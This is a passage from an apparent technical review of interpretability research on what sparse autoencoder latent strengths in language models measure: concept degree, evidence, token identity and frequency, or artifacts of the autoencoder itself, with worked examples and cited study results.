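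Vague words make the experiment harder because degree and evidence rise together. People disagree about whether lukewarm soup is hot, and more of them would call it hot as its temperature rises. A clean test needs an amount that isn't open to this kind of disagreement, such as a price or a weight in milligrams.

### Arabic script and a measure of evidence

Bricken and colleagues compared the strength of their latent for Arabic script with an independent score. They chose script because a computer can check it, as Arabic letters occupy fixed blocks of the Unicode standard. For each string $s$, they estimated

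$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)}$$

which compares how common the string is in Arabic script with how common it is in the whole dataset. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is the same as $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s) / P(\text{Arabic})$. The score is therefore a measure of evidence, namely how much the string raises the probability that the text is in Arabic script. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's strength had a correlation of 0.74 with the score, after they thresholded the score at zero. The rise in the share of Arabic with strength, from 25% to 98%, also fits the evidence reading.

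The correlation is weaker support for a graded reading than it looks, because a latent that was only ever on or off could have produced it. When both things are rare, the correlation between two on/off variables is roughly

$$\sqrt{\text{share of firings that are correct} \times \text{share of cases found}}$$

The first share is 81% for this latent. If the latent was also active on 68% of Arabic tokens, the formula would give 0.74 even ignoring differences in strength. For a second latent, which responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues reduced the score to two values before comparing, and found a correlation of 0.8.

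An exact version of the score would also be the same for every string that occurs only in Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens, so each of these strings would get a ratio of 1/0.0013, or about 770. If the latent has strength 3 on one such string and 6 on another, the score can't explain the difference, since both strings are conclusive evidence of Arabic. Only ambiguous strings, such as fragments of characters that several scripts share, would get intermediate scores.

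The share of correct firings could also rise from 25% to 98% with strength if the feature were either fully on or fully off, with a little interference from other features. Nearly all the strong activations would then be correct, and most of the weak ones would be noise. An observer could use strength as evidence even though the model itself had no graded confidence, so the rise is not enough to establish the evidence reading.

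One result suggests that the differences in strength aren't all noise. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and found a matching Arabic latent. The two latents' strengths correlated at 0.91, and they agreed especially closely in the main group of Arabic tokens. Something in the text apparently makes both latents activate more strongly on some Arabic tokens than on others. It could be the evidence that the text is Arabic or the degree to which it is, but because both models were trained on the same data, it could also be how common each token was in that data.

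### Specificity and sensitivity

Few concepts can be identified by checking whether characters belong to a Unicode block, so researchers have used language models to judge whether abstract concepts are present. They have measured specificity and sensitivity, which Anthropic's July 2024 updates define. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires, which statisticians would usually call precision. Sensitivity is the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. Suppose 1,000 passages are about brains and a latent fires on 100 passages, 95 of them about brains. Its specificity is 95% and its sensitivity is 9.5%.

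Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate examples for four latents, and specificity fell along with activation strength. These ratings fit the degree view slightly better than the Arabic test does, because many of the weaker examples were about related things. The Golden Gate Bridge latent activated more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and landmarks in San Francisco. It is clear from the text that these aren't the Golden Gate Bridge, so low confidence doesn't explain the weaker activations well. But a bridge in another city isn't a small amount of the Golden Gate Bridge either. Strength seems to vary with similarity to a central example, which is a looser idea of degree than the one that applies to heat.

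Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of texts that contain the concept. Anthropic's team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of the same four concepts and rate the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The team told it to consider how often the snippet mentions the concept and how central the concept is to the snippet's meaning, so the rating measures degree. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed on ratings, and spot checks by people were reassuring. Too few snippets were about the Golden Gate Bridge, so the team examined only the other three latents.

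A latent counted as detecting its concept if it was active on any token in the snippet. Even by this lenient standard, the three latents failed to fire on most of the highly relevant snippets. A passage about why axons fail to grow through scar tissue in the central nervous system got a 10 for brain science, but the brain science latent didn't fire on any of it. The tourist attractions latent didn't fire on a passage about Angkor Wat that got a 9. Other latents in the SAE fired on more of these snippets, but they were often about something slightly different. The most sensitive one for brain science seemed to respond to experimental methods in studies with human subjects. Tourist attractions was the only concept for which the team found a latent that fired on every snippet rated at least 9, and that latent responds to the history of such places.

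This result counts against the simple form of both readings. A strength of zero should mean that the concept is absent or that the model has no evidence of it, and neither is plausible for a paragraph about axons. The team explains the result by suggesting that several latents share a broad topic, each covering some of the contexts in which it comes up. They found a latent that tends to fire near the word "brain", often where the original latent is inactive. If so, a latent's strength could still measure degree or evidence, but for a narrower concept than its label names. The team couldn't fully account for the missed snippets this way, and they allow that their SAEs may fail to capture part of what the model represents.

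### Human ratings of 360 words

The best support for the view that strength measures a concept's degree comes from directions that researchers construct themselves rather than from SAEs. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on scales like soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. They kept 32 scales, with about 24 ratings per word on each. They then put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the model's activation vectors for that word. To get a direction for a scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences. The position of "army" along the soft–hard direction is the model's counterpart to the human rating.

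Positions and ratings were positively correlated on all 32 scales, from a little above 0.3 on the weakest to more than 0.8 on the strongest. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.2 3B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Position accounts for 64% of the variance in the ratings when the correlation is 0.8 but only 9% when it is 0.3, so on some scales the direction predicts the ratings poorly. However, people were rating qualities such as how soft a thing seems, and there was no uncertainty about which word the model was processing. That makes it hard to explain the agreement as confidence that a concept is present.

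In the same study, a word's position on one scale doesn't measure that quality alone, because the scales overlap in the model roughly as they do in people's minds. If the 32 directions were at right angles, any three dimensions would hold about 9% of their variance, but the top three held more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word along one direction, the model's ratings of it on other scales shifted in proportion to the overlap. Pushing "piano" towards beautiful would also tend to make the model rate it as softer. Part of a word's position on soft–hard may therefore come from how pleasant it is.

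Unlike these directions, a latent can't have a strength below zero, so a scale with two ends would need at least two latents, one for soft and one for hard. The constructed directions measure a contrast. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used synthetic stories to build such directions for 1,036 pairs of concepts. They point out that one concept can give different directions depending on what it is contrasted with. For example, more "honesty" along an honesty–deception direction needn't mean more honesty along an honesty–tact direction.

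Their results also show that detecting a concept is very different from measuring it. With only eight stories for each side, a direction had an 81% to 93% chance, depending on the model, of ranking a random new story with the concept above a random new one with its opposite. Yet two directions built from different sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, an angle of more than 60 degrees. Both would detect the concept, but they might disagree considerably about which of two stories had more of it. With 500 stories a side for each direction, the cosine rose above 0.99. A latent that passes a detection test may be more like a direction built from eight stories a side than one built from 500, and the test wouldn't reveal this.

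### Changing only the dose

The survey compared words that differ in much besides their meaning. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, kept the wording almost constant and changed a number. To find a direction for each of 171 emotions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories per emotion in which a character feels it. They averaged the model's activation vectors over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text.

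In one prompt, a user says they have taken a certain number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain. The researchers varied the number from a safe dose to a dangerous one and measured activation along emotion directions at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. As the dose increased, activation rose along the "afraid" direction and fell along the "calm" direction, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers.

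Two versions of a second prompt differed only in one digit of the dose, which was either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, activation along "terrified" was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was largest at the colon before the reply. Because the colon is the same token in both prompts, something about the prompt's meaning must explain the gap there, rather than the token's identity or frequency.

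Sofroniew and colleagues got a similar result with negation. The early layers responded about equally to an emotion word whether a user claimed to feel the emotion or not to feel it. By the late layers, the activation for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. So strength may reflect a word's usual tone in an early layer and the sentence's meaning in a late one. Two studies that read different layers could easily disagree about what strength measures.

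The dose test is the clearest evidence that a direction can track a quantity, but it doesn't separate degree from evidence, because 8,000 mg is both a worse overdose and more clearly an overdose. A variant could separate them by comparing a user who certainly took 4,000 mg with one who took either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and can't remember which. The directions also come from labeled stories, so the researchers chose in advance what to look for. An SAE is trained without those labels, and it might divide fear among several latents, as appears to have happened with brain science.

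A partial replication of the study complicates the idea that strength belongs to a word. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, built the same 171 directions in Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training. The geometry mostly replicated, though he didn't attempt the steering experiments. But in ordinary text, at least 52% of the directions had their highest activation on tokens that, by their structure, carry no concept. Even in documents that contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that models summarise sentiment at neutral positions such as punctuation, and the same may be happening here. If so, strength measures something about a stretch of text, and it isn't necessarily highest on the token that names the concept.

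### Weak activations

Critics of both readings point to weak activations, which often make little sense. If strength measures degree, a weak activation should mark a mild case of the concept. Templeton and colleagues report that their latent for transit infrastructure fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. A hole through a part resembles a tunnel, but the instructions are not a mild case of transit infrastructure.

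The evidence view explains weak activations better than the degree view does, because it predicts that most of them will be false alarms. If a given strength means a 25% chance that the text is Arabic, three out of four activations at that strength should be on text that isn't Arabic. A 25% chance is still about 190 times Arabic's share of the dataset, so even the weakest activations of the Arabic latent are informative. However, the evidence view requires false alarms to occur on text that could be mistaken for the concept, such as a fragment of a character from another script, so activations on clearly unrelated text count against it.

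Templeton and colleagues don't expect very weak activations to mean much. They found that rounding these activations down to zero can improve specificity without greatly increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. Someone who accepts this can apply the graded reading only to strong activations, but then needs a way to decide where the meaningful range begins.

### Latents that are only on or off

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried removing the gradation. They worried that the exact strength of each SAE latent hides information people can't interpret. Their binary coders keep the $k$ largest pre-activations, as a TopK SAE does, and then replace every positive value with 1. They applied this to SAEs and to transcoders, which are similar networks that predict the output of a feedforward block from its input. Binarising the model's own nodes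 is a different experiment, which tests whether the model depends on the exact values. Most of the comparisons used SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model.

To compare the results, Quirke and colleagues needed an auto-interpretation method that covers both weak and strong activations. They recorded each latent's activations over 10 million tokens, sorted them from weakest to strongest, split them into ten equal groups (deciles) and drew examples from each. A language model read 40 of these examples and wrote an explanation of the latent. It then used the explanation to judge which of 100 new sequences activated the latent. The set contained 50 that did, again drawn from all deciles, and 50 random ones that didn't. In a variant called fuzzing, the model saw a highlighted token and decided whether the latent was active on it. Quirke and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines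 the share of positive answers that were correct with the share of real activations the model found.

Averaged over latents, binary transcoders matched or beat ordinary ones on the fuzzing test in every layer and at every value of $k$. However, substituting a binary transcoder's output into the language model raised the model's prediction loss more than substituting an ordinary one's. Some binary latents also fired extremely often. In one layer, the most active binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, while no ordinary latent fired on more than 10%. A few such latents barely affect a plain average, but they have a large effect when latents are weighted by firing frequency, because one that fires on half of all tokens counts as much as 500 that each fire on one token in a thousand. With that weighting, the binary transcoders lost their advantage and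 often scored lower than ordinary ones.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from the weak activations moved into the very frequent latents. If so, the weak activations weren't just noise, and removing them only moved the problem elsewhere. The evidence is mixed. On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary transcoder scored higher than the ordinary one on fuzzing even after weighting, at 0.80 against 0.66. With only one run per design, that could be luck, but the negative result may not hold for larger models. After further training, the binary transcoders also did better in three of four layers when a simple classifier had to recognise concepts from a few latents, so strength may add little to recognising that a concept is present.

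### What sampling by decile misses

Sampling by decile is better than looking only at top examples, but a label can still score well while being wrong about weak activations. Quirke and colleagues describe an ordinary latent that fires inside Python documentation strings in its top seven deciles and on many other kinds of text in the lower ones. A label that covered the top seven deciles perfectly and missed the rest would match 35 of the 50 activating examples with no false positives, for an F1 score of 0.82.

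Like Gao and colleagues' scoring method, this one treats a latent as either on or off. To test a graded reading, the judge would have to rank two activating examples.

Random negatives make the task easier than it should be. One binary latent got perfect scores with an explanation about the verb "search" and its variants, but Quirke and colleagues found several instances of these words on which the latent didn't fire. Random text rarely contains "search", so the test was very unlikely to include such instances. The researchers suggest choosing negatives that resemble the activating examples.

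Testing on equal numbers of positives and negatives can also overstate how often an explanation's positive predictions are correct. If an explanation matches 90% of real activations and 10% of other sequences, 90% of its positive predictions are correct in a balanced test. When the latent is active in only one sequence out of 100, about 8% are correct. This matters most for weak activations, because an explanation broad enough to cover them is likely to cover a lot of text on which the latent is inactive.

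### Whether weak activations matter to the model

People who think weak activations matter reply that the model still uses them. Deleting them raises the prediction loss, though by less than deleting the strong ones. A later computation may also depend on several weak inputs at once, and someone who has interpreted each latent only at high strength won't understand that computation.

Bricken and colleagues provide some support. They set the Arabic latent to zero in examples where it was strong and in others where it was about half as strong, and looked at which predictions changed. In both, the latent had been helping the model predict Arabic, and the effects were larger where it was more active. However, half strength isn't weak, and the correct label for this latent was known.

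They also recommend weighting activations by strength before judging how much the weak ones matter. Suppose a latent has strength 0.5 on 900 tokens and strength 6 on 100. The weak activations are 90% of the count but only 43% of the total strength (450 of 1,050). That share is too large to ignore, but it is less than half their share of the count. For the Arabic latent, most of the total strength came from text in Arabic script.

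The higher loss of the binary coders also supports this view, but it isn't decisive. With the same number of active latents, a coder whose latents can only be 0 or 1 can produce far fewer distinct outputs than one whose latents can vary in strength. It would therefore reconstruct activation vectors less accurately, and so probably raise the loss, even if the strengths had no meaning that a person could name.

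An effect on the loss also doesn't show that a latent's label is right. The Python latent's weak activations, for example, may help the model predict text that has nothing to do with Python. Quirke and colleagues tested whether interpretability and effect on the loss are linked. They sorted the latents of a binary transcoder by interpretability, divided them into groups with about the same number of firings, and deleted one group at a time. Nearly all groups had about the same effect on the loss, and the only exceptions were two groups near the very top of the interpretability range. For most latents, then, the size of the effect didn't indicate whether the label was right.

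## The view that strength follows token identity and frequency

How strongly a latent activates can depend mostly on the current token, even when the latent has a sensible label. On this view, a "dogs" latent activates more strongly on " dogs" than on " Dog" because the two are separate vocabulary entries with separate vectors, and the SAE happens to fit one of them better. Frequency matters because an SAE best fits what appears most often in its training data.

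The view has a reasonable basis, because each layer adds to a token's embedding instead of replacing it, so the token's identity is usually still present many layers later. Unlike the readings based on meaning, the view predicts that the same token should activate a latent at about the same strength wherever it appears. If frequency matters as well, strength should also vary with how common the token is, though either prediction could be right without the other.

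### Why common tokens get their own latents

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) attribute the token's influence to SAE training text, where short sequences of common tokens recur often and almost every longer context is unique. In a longer post with the same title, they estimate that about 2,000 short sequences may appear over a million times as often as others when an SAE is trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

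An SAE can therefore reduce its average error by memorising the vectors of common tokens. In public SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Dooms and Wilhelm found that more common tokens had smaller errors and activated fewer latents. They infer that the most common tokens each have their own latent, while less common tokens share one with tokens of similar meaning.

This matters because a token's vector in the middle of a text is usually very similar to the vector the model produces when that token stands alone after the beginning-of-text marker. They found this in all the models and layers they compared.

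Sharing a latent is enough to produce graded strengths across word forms. In GPT-2, closely related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" generally have a cosine between 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose it is 0.65, both vectors have length 10, and the SAE has one latent for the pair. If the two forms are equally common in training, the direction with the smallest squared error lies halfway between them, and both get a strength of 9.1 (ignoring the bias and the penalty). If "cat" is nine times as common as "Cat", that direction moves to within about 3 degrees of "cat", and the strengths become 10.0 and 6.9. Nothing in the example represents a degree of cat, and the model's vectors are the same in both cases, so the difference between 10.0 and 6.9 comes entirely from the mix of tokens in the SAE's training text.

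To see how much of a real SAE works this way, Dooms and Wilhelm passed single tokens through GPT-2 Small and recorded which latents responded at layer 8, two thirds of the way through the model. They found that 76% of the layer's latents responded to at least one token. They then tried to use these responses to predict which tokens would activate each latent in ordinary text. Among the latents that had responded, the top token matched for 39%, and at least one token matched for 66%. Single tokens without context therefore predicted something about what about half of the layer's latents do in context. The 24% of latents that responded to no single token included some that also didn't respond to common longer sequences, which Dooms and Wilhelm describe as more interesting semantically.

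### A lookup vector for each token

Their remedy is to give the SAE the token for free. They add a table with one vector $T(t)$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, so the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + T(t)$$

Each entry starts as half of the vector that the model produces for the token alone, and training then adjusts it. With these entries, a latent that only rebuilds a token's usual vector is mostly redundant.

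With the table, the SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality 6 to 10 times faster and with about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded to any single token on its own. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated the complexity of 20 latents from each SAE, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep semantics). They found that the table raised the average for TopK SAEs from 1.7 to 3.0, but they warn against reading much into so small a sample. One drawback of the table was that between 10% and 50% of the latents in most of the GPT-2 SAEs never fired.

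These gains suggest that ordinary SAEs of this size use a good part of their capacity to represent token identity, but they don't show that the remaining strengths measure meaning. The table affects only the decoder. The encoder still receives the whole activation vector, including the part that comes from the token, so a latent in a tokenized SAE can still be stronger on " dog" than on " Dog". Dooms and Wilhelm didn't compare word forms, so their results don't show whether the table narrows such gaps.

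Dooms and Wilhelm accept that the effect could be weaker in larger models, which use more context, and in larger SAEs, which have more latents. Still, the table also helped in Pythia 1.4B, a model about ten times the size of GPT-2 Small, where it cut the added prediction loss at layer 16 from 8.1% to 5.5%. Larger SAEs may even strengthen the effect. When Dooms and Wilhelm compared GPT-2 SAEs of increasing width, each latent responded strongly to fewer tokens as width grew, because the wider SAEs had enough latents to dedicate some to individual tokens.

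### A direction for token frequency

Frequency may also affect strength through the language model itself. The forum post *LLMs universally learn a feature representing token frequency* reports that language models have a direction in their embedding table along which a token's position tracks the logarithm of its frequency. The post reports this direction in 20 models with between 10 million and 70 billion parameters, including base, chat and code models.

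The method is a form of linear regression. It splits the embedding table into its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the tokens vary along them. It then regresses log frequency on each component separately, keeps the components with a statistically significant relationship, and builds the frequency direction from those. The correlation between a token's position along that direction and its log frequency was typically around 0.9. The direction also appears in the table that turns the model's final vector into scores for the next token.

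For 18 of the models, the author had no access to the training text, so he used counts from OpenWebText. The correlation was weakest in the CodeGemma models, probably because their training text was mostly code. To check the result against known frequencies, he trained two small models on the works of Shakespeare, and one of them gave the highest correlation of any model. This is limited confirmation, because these models process text one character at a time. Their vocabulary has only a few dozen entries, and a regression with many components to choose from can easily fit so few points.

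A commenter on the post asked whether the model learns this direction at all. Rare tokens get little training and may stay near their random starting values, so the direction would mark tokens the model has learned very little about. The author agreed that this applies to tokens that never or hardly ever occur. If the vectors of rare tokens are undertrained, a "dogs" latent could activate weakly on a rare spelling because the model never properly learned that the spelling means "dog".

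Suppose the direction is real and survives into the layer that the SAE reads. Let $F$ be the direction, with length one, and let $\phi(t)$ be the position of token $t$ along it. If a latent's encoder direction $w_i$ overlaps with $F$, and $a_i$ is what the latent would read from its own concept, its value before ReLU is

$$p_i(t) = a_i + (w_i \cdot F)\,\phi(t) + b_i$$

For example, the concept might contribute 2 to a "dogs" latent on both " dog" and " DOG", with a bias of −1 and an overlap of 0.15 with $F$. If the common form is at +4 along $F$ and the rare form is at −4, the latent's strength is 1.6 on the common form and 0.4 on the rare one, even though the model represents "dog" equally in both. An overlap of −0.15 would swap the two strengths.

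As the linear representation hypothesis describes, frequency in this example is a graded quantity stored along a direction. It also contributes to the activation of a latent that people have labeled "dogs". If this explanation holds across many latents, the slope of strength against log frequency should be steeper where the overlap with $F$ is larger, and negative where the overlap is negative. If rare tokens instead had weaker vectors in general, nearly all latents would be lower for them. The post doesn't measure either pattern or establish how far the direction persists beyond the embedding table.

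There is some reason to doubt that the model relies much on this direction. Pushing GPT-2 Small's final vector along it changed the output as expected, from " Paris" to the rarer " Cologne" one way and to the more common " London" and then " New" the other way. But this took a much larger push than unrelated features usually need. An SAE could still be affected, because its encoder can pick up a direction whether or not the model uses it.

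In late layers, the frequency that matters is often that of the next token rather than the one just read. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a direction in the output table that pulls the model's predictions toward the overall frequencies of words. The final vector's component along this direction reflects how much the model is relying on those frequencies. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) notes that earlier work found individual neurons that shift token scores in proportion to frequency, and *The Direction of Ignorance* explains these neurons as writing into this one direction. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studies a similar effect in many models, where a few dimensions of the last layer have extreme values on most inputs and favour common next words unless the other dimensions outweigh them. A late-layer latent that overlaps with any of these would vary with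 the model's uncertainty about the next token, even if the current token stayed the same.

### Latents that respond to one word

The clearest cases for the token view are latents that fire on a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for them among 3.9 million latents from six models. They counted a latent only if its second-strongest activation was at most 70% of its strongest, at least 60% of its top 20 tokens were variants of the same word, and that word was complete rather than a fragment.

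Only 364 latents in GPT-2 Small passed, about 0.1% of the total across its 12 layers, and 331 of those were in the earliest layer. Layer 8 had one, although Dooms and Wilhelm found that 76% of the latents there responded to single tokens. Looser thresholds raise the total to 7,171, or 2.4% of all latents. Both groups studied the same public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, so the gap comes mainly from their definitions. A latent can respond to " dog" on its own and also to fifty other tokens. Latents whose behaviour depends partly on the token are common, at least in GPT-2, but latents that detect a single word are rare outside its earliest layer. In Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues found these single-word latents spread across the layers.

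In GPT-2's earliest layer, two thirds of the single-word latents were for words of middling frequency, ranked between about 1,000 and 10,000. Cho and colleagues suggest that these words are common enough to deserve a latent, while the most common ones depend too much on context to need one. That doesn't sit easily with the claim that the most common tokens are the first to get their own latents. But the bands differ greatly in size. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which gives the following rates:

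| Frequency rank | Share of single-word latents | Share of other latents | Tokens in the band | Single-word latents per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% | 9,000 | 2.4 |
| Over 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% | about 40,000 | 0.2 |

Counted per token, the most common words are nearly as likely to have a latent as words of middling frequency, and rare words are about a tenth as likely. This fits Dooms and Wilhelm's account fairly well. The count includes only complete words, so it excludes word fragments and punctuation, and some punctuation marks are among the most common tokens.

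Even these latents fire on more than one token. One that is strongest on "climbing" also fires on "climb", "climbed", "climbs" and "climber". Its second-strongest activation is 61% of its strongest, but it would be odd to say that "climbed" expresses the idea of climbing only 61% as much. Another, strongest on "Parks", also fires on "parks", "Park" and "parking", which looks like a response to spelling. But it fires on "Recreation" too, presumably because of the phrase "Parks and Recreation".

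Cho and colleagues then removed such latents, selecting for this experiment those whose decoder direction closely matched one token's embedding. Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its strength times its decoder direction from the activation vector and measured the change in the model's score for the latent's token. To control for strength, they compared each latent with random latents of similar strength from the same SAE. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, removing a single-token latent lowered its token's score more than removing the random latents did.

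Removal lowered the score more in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter, which cut the token's odds by about 2% and 23%. Across the Gemma models, removal in early layers disrupted the layers that followed roughly 4 to 16 times as much as removal in late layers. So early latents seem to pass the word's identity on to later computation, while late ones act directly on the output.

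Llama 3.1 8B doesn't follow this pattern. Its largest drop, 1.83, came in the second layer, and by the second-to-last layer the drop was only 0.11. Yet when Cho and colleagues read the predictions directly from the layer where they had removed the latent, the token's rank stayed within twice its earlier value for 98% of latents, compared with 71% in Gemma 2 2B. Other latents apparently supplied the same information. If several latents jointly identify a word, the strength of any one of them understates how firmly the model has identified it, by an amount that depends on the SAE.

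These experiments show that some latents encode token identity and that the model uses this information. They provide less evidence about gradation, because each removal reduces a latent from its full strength to zero.

### Inserting tokens into ordinary text

One would expect abstract latents to depend less on particular tokens. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using latents that appear to respond to reasoning. They recorded each latent's highest activation in 64-token passages of step-by-step reasoning and of general web text, then selected the 100 latents that differed most between the two. For each of these latents, they found the tokens with the highest average activation and inserted a few into the web text, for instance three at the start.

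In their main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the latents rose noticeably as a result. The strengths came surprisingly close to those on real reasoning in Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, although this was the least token-sensitive of the main configurations:

| Text | Mean strength | Median strength |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Web text with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning text | 558.3 | 144.2 |

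Inserting a few tokens closed 94% of the gap measured by means, but 36% measured by medians. The medians are probably the better guide to a typical case, because the means depend heavily on a small number of very large values. Both figures also use whichever insertion method worked best for each latent, which favours the token view. The effects were much weaker in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where around half of the latents didn't respond to insertion.

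Ma and colleagues then examined latents that had not responded. They had a language model write text that contained no reasoning but would activate these latents, and paraphrase reasoning passages to keep the meaning but remove the activation. A paraphrase counted only if the latent's highest activation fell below 5% of its maximum on the original passages. They found no genuine reasoning features among the latents they examined. If a latent's activation nearly disappears when only the wording changes, it isn't measuring an amount of reasoning. But the search allowed up to ten attempts to find such cases, so it shows that a change in wording can nearly eliminate the activation, but not how often this happens in ordinary text.

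Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why SAE features might track tokens rather than the behaviour behind them. Reasoning can take many forms, so its representation may be spread over many directions, while a word like "wait" has one. Suppose a vector has a component of 3 along the direction for "wait" and another component of 3 spread evenly over 100 other directions, which puts 0.3 on each. If an L1 penalty subtracts 0.5 from every coefficient, "wait" keeps a strength of 2.5 and the other coefficients become zero, although the two components were equally large. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this and a similar result for TopK. They present it as a simplified model of how SAEs encode text, and it assumes that the directions are at exact right angles.

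The insertion test uses the highest activation in each 64-token passage, so one inserted "wait" can set the value for the whole passage. This shows that the token is enough to produce a strong activation, but not that two occurrences of "wait" in different contexts would activate the feature equally strongly, as the identity view predicts.

### One token in many contexts

Latents that respond to many tokens are a problem for the identity view. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied fires on many different strings, and no single token explains what they have in common. Assigning the latent a separate fixed strength for every token in the script would list the strengths without giving a reason for them. The obvious reason is that the tokens are all Arabic.

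The opposite case, where one token activates many latents, is a bigger problem for the view. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, ran 10,000 documents through Gemma 2 9B and recorded which of about a million latents fired on which tokens. At layer 20, the full stop alone activated 51% of the latents that fired at all, and the ten most common tokens together activated 76%. At layer 9, nearer the start of the model, the ten tokens activated 49%. These percentages are high partly because common tokens occur so often that even a latent that rarely fires by mistake will eventually do so on one of them, and a single weak activation was enough to count.

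An example in the same paper is harder to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues asked the model to name the capital of Russia in Chinese, then changed "Russia" to "UK". A latent for speaking Chinese and one for the country fired on the words themselves and again on later tokens such as the colon, "the" and the line break. Different country latents were active on the line break in the two prompts, although it is the same token with the same frequency, so token identity and frequency cannot explain the difference. The overdose experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because the response at an identical colon changed with the dose.

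The identity view therefore can't be right in general. It works best in early layers and on words with a meaning of their own, which is where people most often compare word forms. Ma and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much room the view leaves for other explanations. For each of their "reasoning" latents, they calculated what share of the total activation came from its 30 strongest tokens. The average ranged from 40% to 71% depending on the model, layer and data, so a few tokens accounted for a large part of the activation, but not all of it.

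### Separating frequency from its confounds

Frequency is harder to assess than identity because common tokens differ from rare ones in many other ways, most obviously in meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that 122 tokens, mostly punctuation and words like "of" and "the", made up 40% of a billion-token sample. Correlating activation strength with frequency across the whole vocabulary would therefore largely mean comparing grammar words with nouns and names.

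Comparing forms of one word removes most of that difference but confounds capitalisation with frequency, since " Dog" is both capitalised and rarer than " dog". Words that are more common capitalised can separate the two. If capitalisation itself weakens activation, a latent should activate less strongly on " London" than on " london", just as activation is weaker on " Dog" than on " dog". If frequency is responsible, the latent should activate more strongly on " London". Nouns that are more common in the plural allow the same comparison for grammatical number. A result favouring frequency would not rule out the evidence reading, because the usual spelling of a city's name may also be better evidence that the text is about the city.

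Context varies with frequency too. Zhang and colleagues show that "of" is spread evenly over documents, while "Tokyo" is concentrated in a few. The average strength on a rare word therefore reflects a narrow range of topics. Researchers can control for this by putting each form into the same set of sentences at the same position, away from the start of the text. The same data would test the identity view. If strength varies much more between forms than across sentences for the same form, token identity explains most of the variation.

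Rare words also tend to have more tokens, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes for the Pythia models. The simplest way to separate frequency from token count is to compare only single-token forms, though this excludes many of the rarest. Another is to split a common word, such as " dog", into two smaller tokens. If the latent is as strong on the last piece as on the whole word, the number of tokens isn't the cause. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the model has rarely seen the word split that way.

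A form can be rare in the text that trained the language model, in the text that trained the SAE, or in both. To separate these effects, researchers can leave the model unchanged and train an SAE on activation vectors sampled so that each form of a word appears equally often. In the "cat" example, this would change the strengths from 10.0 and 6.9 to 9.1 each. Any remaining gap would have to come from the model's own vectors or from some other aspect of SAE training. The comparison would need several SAEs trained with balanced sampling and several trained without it, because changing the random seed changes the latents even on identical data.

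## The view that the autoencoder itself creates the gradation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can assign different strengths to a feature whose strength in the language model is constant. On this view, the model may represent "dog" equally strongly for " dog" and " Dog", and the difference appears only when the SAE breaks the activation vectors into latents. The training loss doesn't prevent this, because several sets of strengths can give a low loss. Uneven token counts in the SAE's training text can produce such a difference, as they did between "cat" and "Cat" in the earlier example. The sparsity penalty, the encoder and the way latents divide up related concepts can also produce one.

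Training a different SAE on the same vectors should change the gap if the SAE creates it, but not if the gap comes from the model.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes the activations of active latents too low. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the encoder both detects which features are present and estimates how much of each is present. The penalty is needed for detection, where it keeps the number of features small, but it only biases the estimates. The paper proposes separating the two tasks so that the penalty acts mainly on detection. The binary coders of Quirke and colleagues, by contrast, only detect features.

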